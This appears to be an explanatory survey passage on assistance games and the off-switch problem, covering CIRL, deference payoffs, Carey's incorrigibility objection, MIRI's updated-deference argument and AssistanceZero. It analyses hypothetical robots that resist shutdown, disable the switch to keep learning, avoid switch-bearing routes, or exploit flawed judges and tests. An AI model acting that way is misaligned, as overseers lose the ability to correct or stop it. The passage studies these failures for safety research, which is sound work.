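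The robot still needs a cautious way to use this belief. Suppose a step on lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected return would take the shortcut through the lava, as the literal robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of possible rewards and plan for the worst of them at each step. Lava then counts as −10, and the robot goes round it. Adding a constant to one of these rewards can change which looks worst, so the robot has to measure them all from a common reference point. The average behaviour on the training maps worked best as that reference point.

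The researchers tested the method in small gridworlds, with test maps that were 5 percent lava. In one version the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but one registered lava as a target and the other registered it as grass. The literal robot headed for the lava, while the cautious one chose a target that both sensors recognised. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square instead of a terrain label. The cautious robot still entered lava less often than the literal one, though both did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on the familiar terrains.

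A robot this cautious also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The method fails if no weighted sum of the features comes close to the true reward. These tests also used a simulated designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) presents an easier approach in which the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the rewards are combined as separate pieces of evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the best use of the remaining uncertainty to be asking the designer further questions.

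### A game in which only the human knows the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes learning the reward and helping the human as a single game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_R; θ), which depends on the state *s*, their actions *a*_H and *a*_R, and parameters θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities by watching the human. Researchers now usually call such games assistance games.

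The robot's payoff is the reward the human actually gets, not a rating, so within the game it gains nothing by merely looking helpful. It also learns to satisfy the human's desires without adopting them as its own. For example, a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning learns to bring that person coffee.

Ordinary IRL assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, but in this game the human has a reason to teach. Suppose a paperclip is worth θ = 0.52 to the human and a staple is worth 0.48. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. At first the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the human makes two paperclips, which is the most valuable choice at that moment, the robot estimates θ at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, for a total of 1.04 + 46.8 = 47.84. If the human makes one of each, the human's own items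 are worth 0.04 less, but the robot infers that the two kinds are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, which are worth 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips. The total is then 1 + 50 = 51.

Without such teaching, a robot may never identify the goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a person whose best actions for the true goal would also be best for another goal. If both goals have the same single best action, a robot that initially assigns each goal a 50 percent probability will continue to do so, however reliable the person is. A person who knows that the robot is learning can choose a less efficient action that reveals the goal.

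### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* uses the same framework to examine when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and only the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A perfect human allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human makes the wrong choice 20 percent of the time, deferring is worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 8 = 3.2, which is still the best option. The result changes when the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is good:

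| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Human's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 0% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 20% | 9.7 | 0 | 7.88 |

With a perfect human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. With the fallible human, the robot defers only when its confidence that the action is good is between 33 and 89 percent. Above that range it acts without deferring, because the human would stop too many good actions.

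Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume more realistically that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A human who wrongly stops the +10 action 20 percent of the time would then allow the −20 action only 6 percent of the time. Deferring is worth 4.3 at 60 percent confidence, but at 99 percent it is worth 7.9 and the robot still acts. If the robot's belief about the action's value is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

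σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how quickly the human's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and a correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring therefore helps when the robot is unsure and the human is more likely to allow better actions. If the switch worked at random, the slope would be zero and the robot would have no reason to leave the switch enabled.

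*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that a robot facing an imperfectly rational human leaves the off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

A system is sometimes right to ignore the human. In the original paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Developers also cannot make a system as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

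Even a perfectly rational human may not be enough if the robot knows things that the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

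| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best reply is to allow the code only on the new system, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The human and assistant do best when the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often.

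All these results assume that there is no penalty for asking the human. In the third row of the first table, deferring is better than acting by only 0.2, so a penalty larger than that would make the robot act without asking.

### When the system is confident and wrong

The robot in the last row of that table acts because it is 99 percent sure. If that confidence came from a faulty model and the true probability is still 60 percent, acting is worth −2, while deferring would have been worth 3.2.

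The human's objections may not correct the robot. It expects the human to be wrong one time in five, so one press of the switch lowers its confidence only from 99 to 96 percent, and it would still rather act. After three independent objections its confidence would be 61 percent, and it would prefer to switch off. But if its model gives the bad outcome a probability of zero, no number of objections will change its confidence.

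Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, bases the objection on a programming error. A robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky action's value and advises the robot. In one case out of ten, a sign error makes the robot calculate that value as 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty robot ignores the advice and takes the risk. Across all games, this leads to a loss of 50 in one game out of twenty, an average loss of 2.5 per game, while the most a game can gain is 2.

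Adding an off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot values the risky action more than shutting down. If programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can advise the safe action and order a shutdown when the robot disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot that can reach its goal by a route without a switch will take that route. Carey considers two fixes. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correct robot shut down for no reason. A reward that exactly compensates the robot for shutting down leaves it indifferent, so it will avoid the switch for even a trivial gain.

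The theorems about deference do not cover these cases, because they assume the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct given the evidence. Checking whether the robot can predict the human's actions would catch some errors, but a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one might predict "the person will act" every time and then always perform the bad one. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that a system might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

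The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, raises a second objection that applies even if the robot learns efficiently. In an essay on *updated deference*, MIRI grants that an uncertain system may prefer being shut down to acting on a guess. But the system may also be able to avoid shutdown, study people until it has learned all it can, and then act. In the 60 percent example, disabling the switch and discovering the action's true value is worth 6, compared with 3.2 for deferring to the fallible human. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges this limitation of its model, in which the human's decision is the only source of information.

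A system that has finished learning no longer has a reason to defer to people, and one that foresees this may resist shutdown from the start. The essay argues that developers cannot avoid this by making some of the uncertainty impossible to resolve, because the system would then maximise the average of the remaining possible rewards. Resistance does little harm if the system has learned the right reward, but a learning rule that leads to a wrong reward is dangerous because the system would stop accepting correction when people most needed to correct it.

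Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange on this point between Russell and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky. Russell gave several replies:

- A system becomes certain of a terrible reward only if its initial beliefs gave the true one a probability of zero, and designers can start it with broad beliefs instead.
- A system whose final reward is only slightly wrong could still leave people far better off than their own efforts would.
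- Continuing to observe is also an action. Unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the system should propose it and wait for permission.
- Writing down a method for learning what people want is much easier than writing down what they want, just as a square-root algorithm is easier to write than the root of a trillion-digit number.

Yudkowsky accepted that values are easier to learn than to specify, but argued that any learning rule people currently know how to state would settle on something far from human values. He added that a system stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree mainly about whether a system could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct.

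The results on misspecification suggest that a system that stays uncertain about its reward could still fail. Broad beliefs about the reward are not enough if the assumed model of human behaviour is wrong, as it was for the short-sighted coffee carrier. Russell's point about small errors also depends on how one measures them, because strong optimisation can turn a small error in a reward into a large loss. But the theorems do not establish Yudkowsky's prediction that every known rule would fail badly. Reward uncertainty is valuable because it gives a system a reason to accept correction while it is still learning from people, but it does not replace a shutdown mechanism that works when the learning has gone wrong.

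### Building houses with AssistanceZero

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because the robot has to plan over everything it might later learn and the number of possibilities grows very quickly. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially by using the fact that the human already knows the reward. Even so, most games researchers solved had about ten possible goals or fewer.

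In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person sees the blueprint. Both gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

The researchers first trained an assistant with PPO, the algorithm many developers use for RLHF. It learned to do almost nothing, probably because early guesses about the blueprint are usually wrong and lose points. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One neural network predicts the blueprint, the person's next action and the value of the current position, and suggests moves. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, uses these predictions to plan ahead. With the same simulated person,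 AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house, compared with 7 percent for the best version of PPO.

Training the assistant required a simulated person, so the researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models of human behaviour. Near-optimal models, which assume that people are almost rational, built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. Assistants trained with those models also did worst when paired with the other models. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitating the recordings with planning.

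The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One predicted what a person would do next, as code autocomplete does. The other was trained further to copy an expert human assistant, which corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, the stage before RLHF. Finally, after a practice round, 16 people each built one house alone and with three different assistants, in random order.

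| Assistant | Blocks placed or removed by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant | Helpfulness rated by real people, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Copy of an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too tall, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

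The experiment shows that a system can act usefully while unsure which of an enormous number of possible goals is the right one. It is weaker evidence that assistance games are better than RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a full RLHF assistant. Raters would have had to compare single moves, such as a step left and a step up, which are hard to judge in isolation. The copying assistant also learned from only nine sessions of expert help, while AssistanceZero practised in simulation with a reward calculated from the true blueprint. Much of the improvement came from the new algorithm, since PPO failed in the same game. The scoring rule was exactly right and nobody tried to switch the assistant off, so the experiment did not test Carey's objection or MIRI's.

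### Assistance games for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how the same approach could replace RLHF for chatbots. The assistant's actions would be its messages, and the hidden goal would be a written task description. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation. Fooling the simulated user would not increase that reward unless the assistant also fooled the judge. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge, which would encourage the assistant to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed. But the judge or the tests would still have errors that the assistant could learn to exploit.

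Later work has developed parts of this plan. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) has a language model write hypotheses about a chatbot user's goals in ordinary words, because nobody can list everything a user might want the way *AssistanceZero* could list every possible blueprint as a grid of blocks. The model revises its hypotheses as the conversation continues, since the user's goals may change.

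Other researchers study when an agent should ask a question. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) argues that models ask safe, generic questions because training data usually rewards fluency rather than informativeness. Its method scores a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal, and the agent asks only if the answer should also help it use its tools. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines a conversational assistance game in which the agent can talk to the user or act. A language model plays the user in its experiments, so how well the agent decides with real users depends on how closely they resemble the simulated one.

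*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains an assistant to help people quickly reach situations where they have many choices, without inferring their goals. In programming, the assistant writes the predictable parts of the code and stops where the next step becomes hard to predict, leaving the design decisions to the person. Not inferring a goal removes the risk of learning the wrong one from the person's behaviour, but it replaces the inferred reward with a fixed assumption that having more options is good for people.
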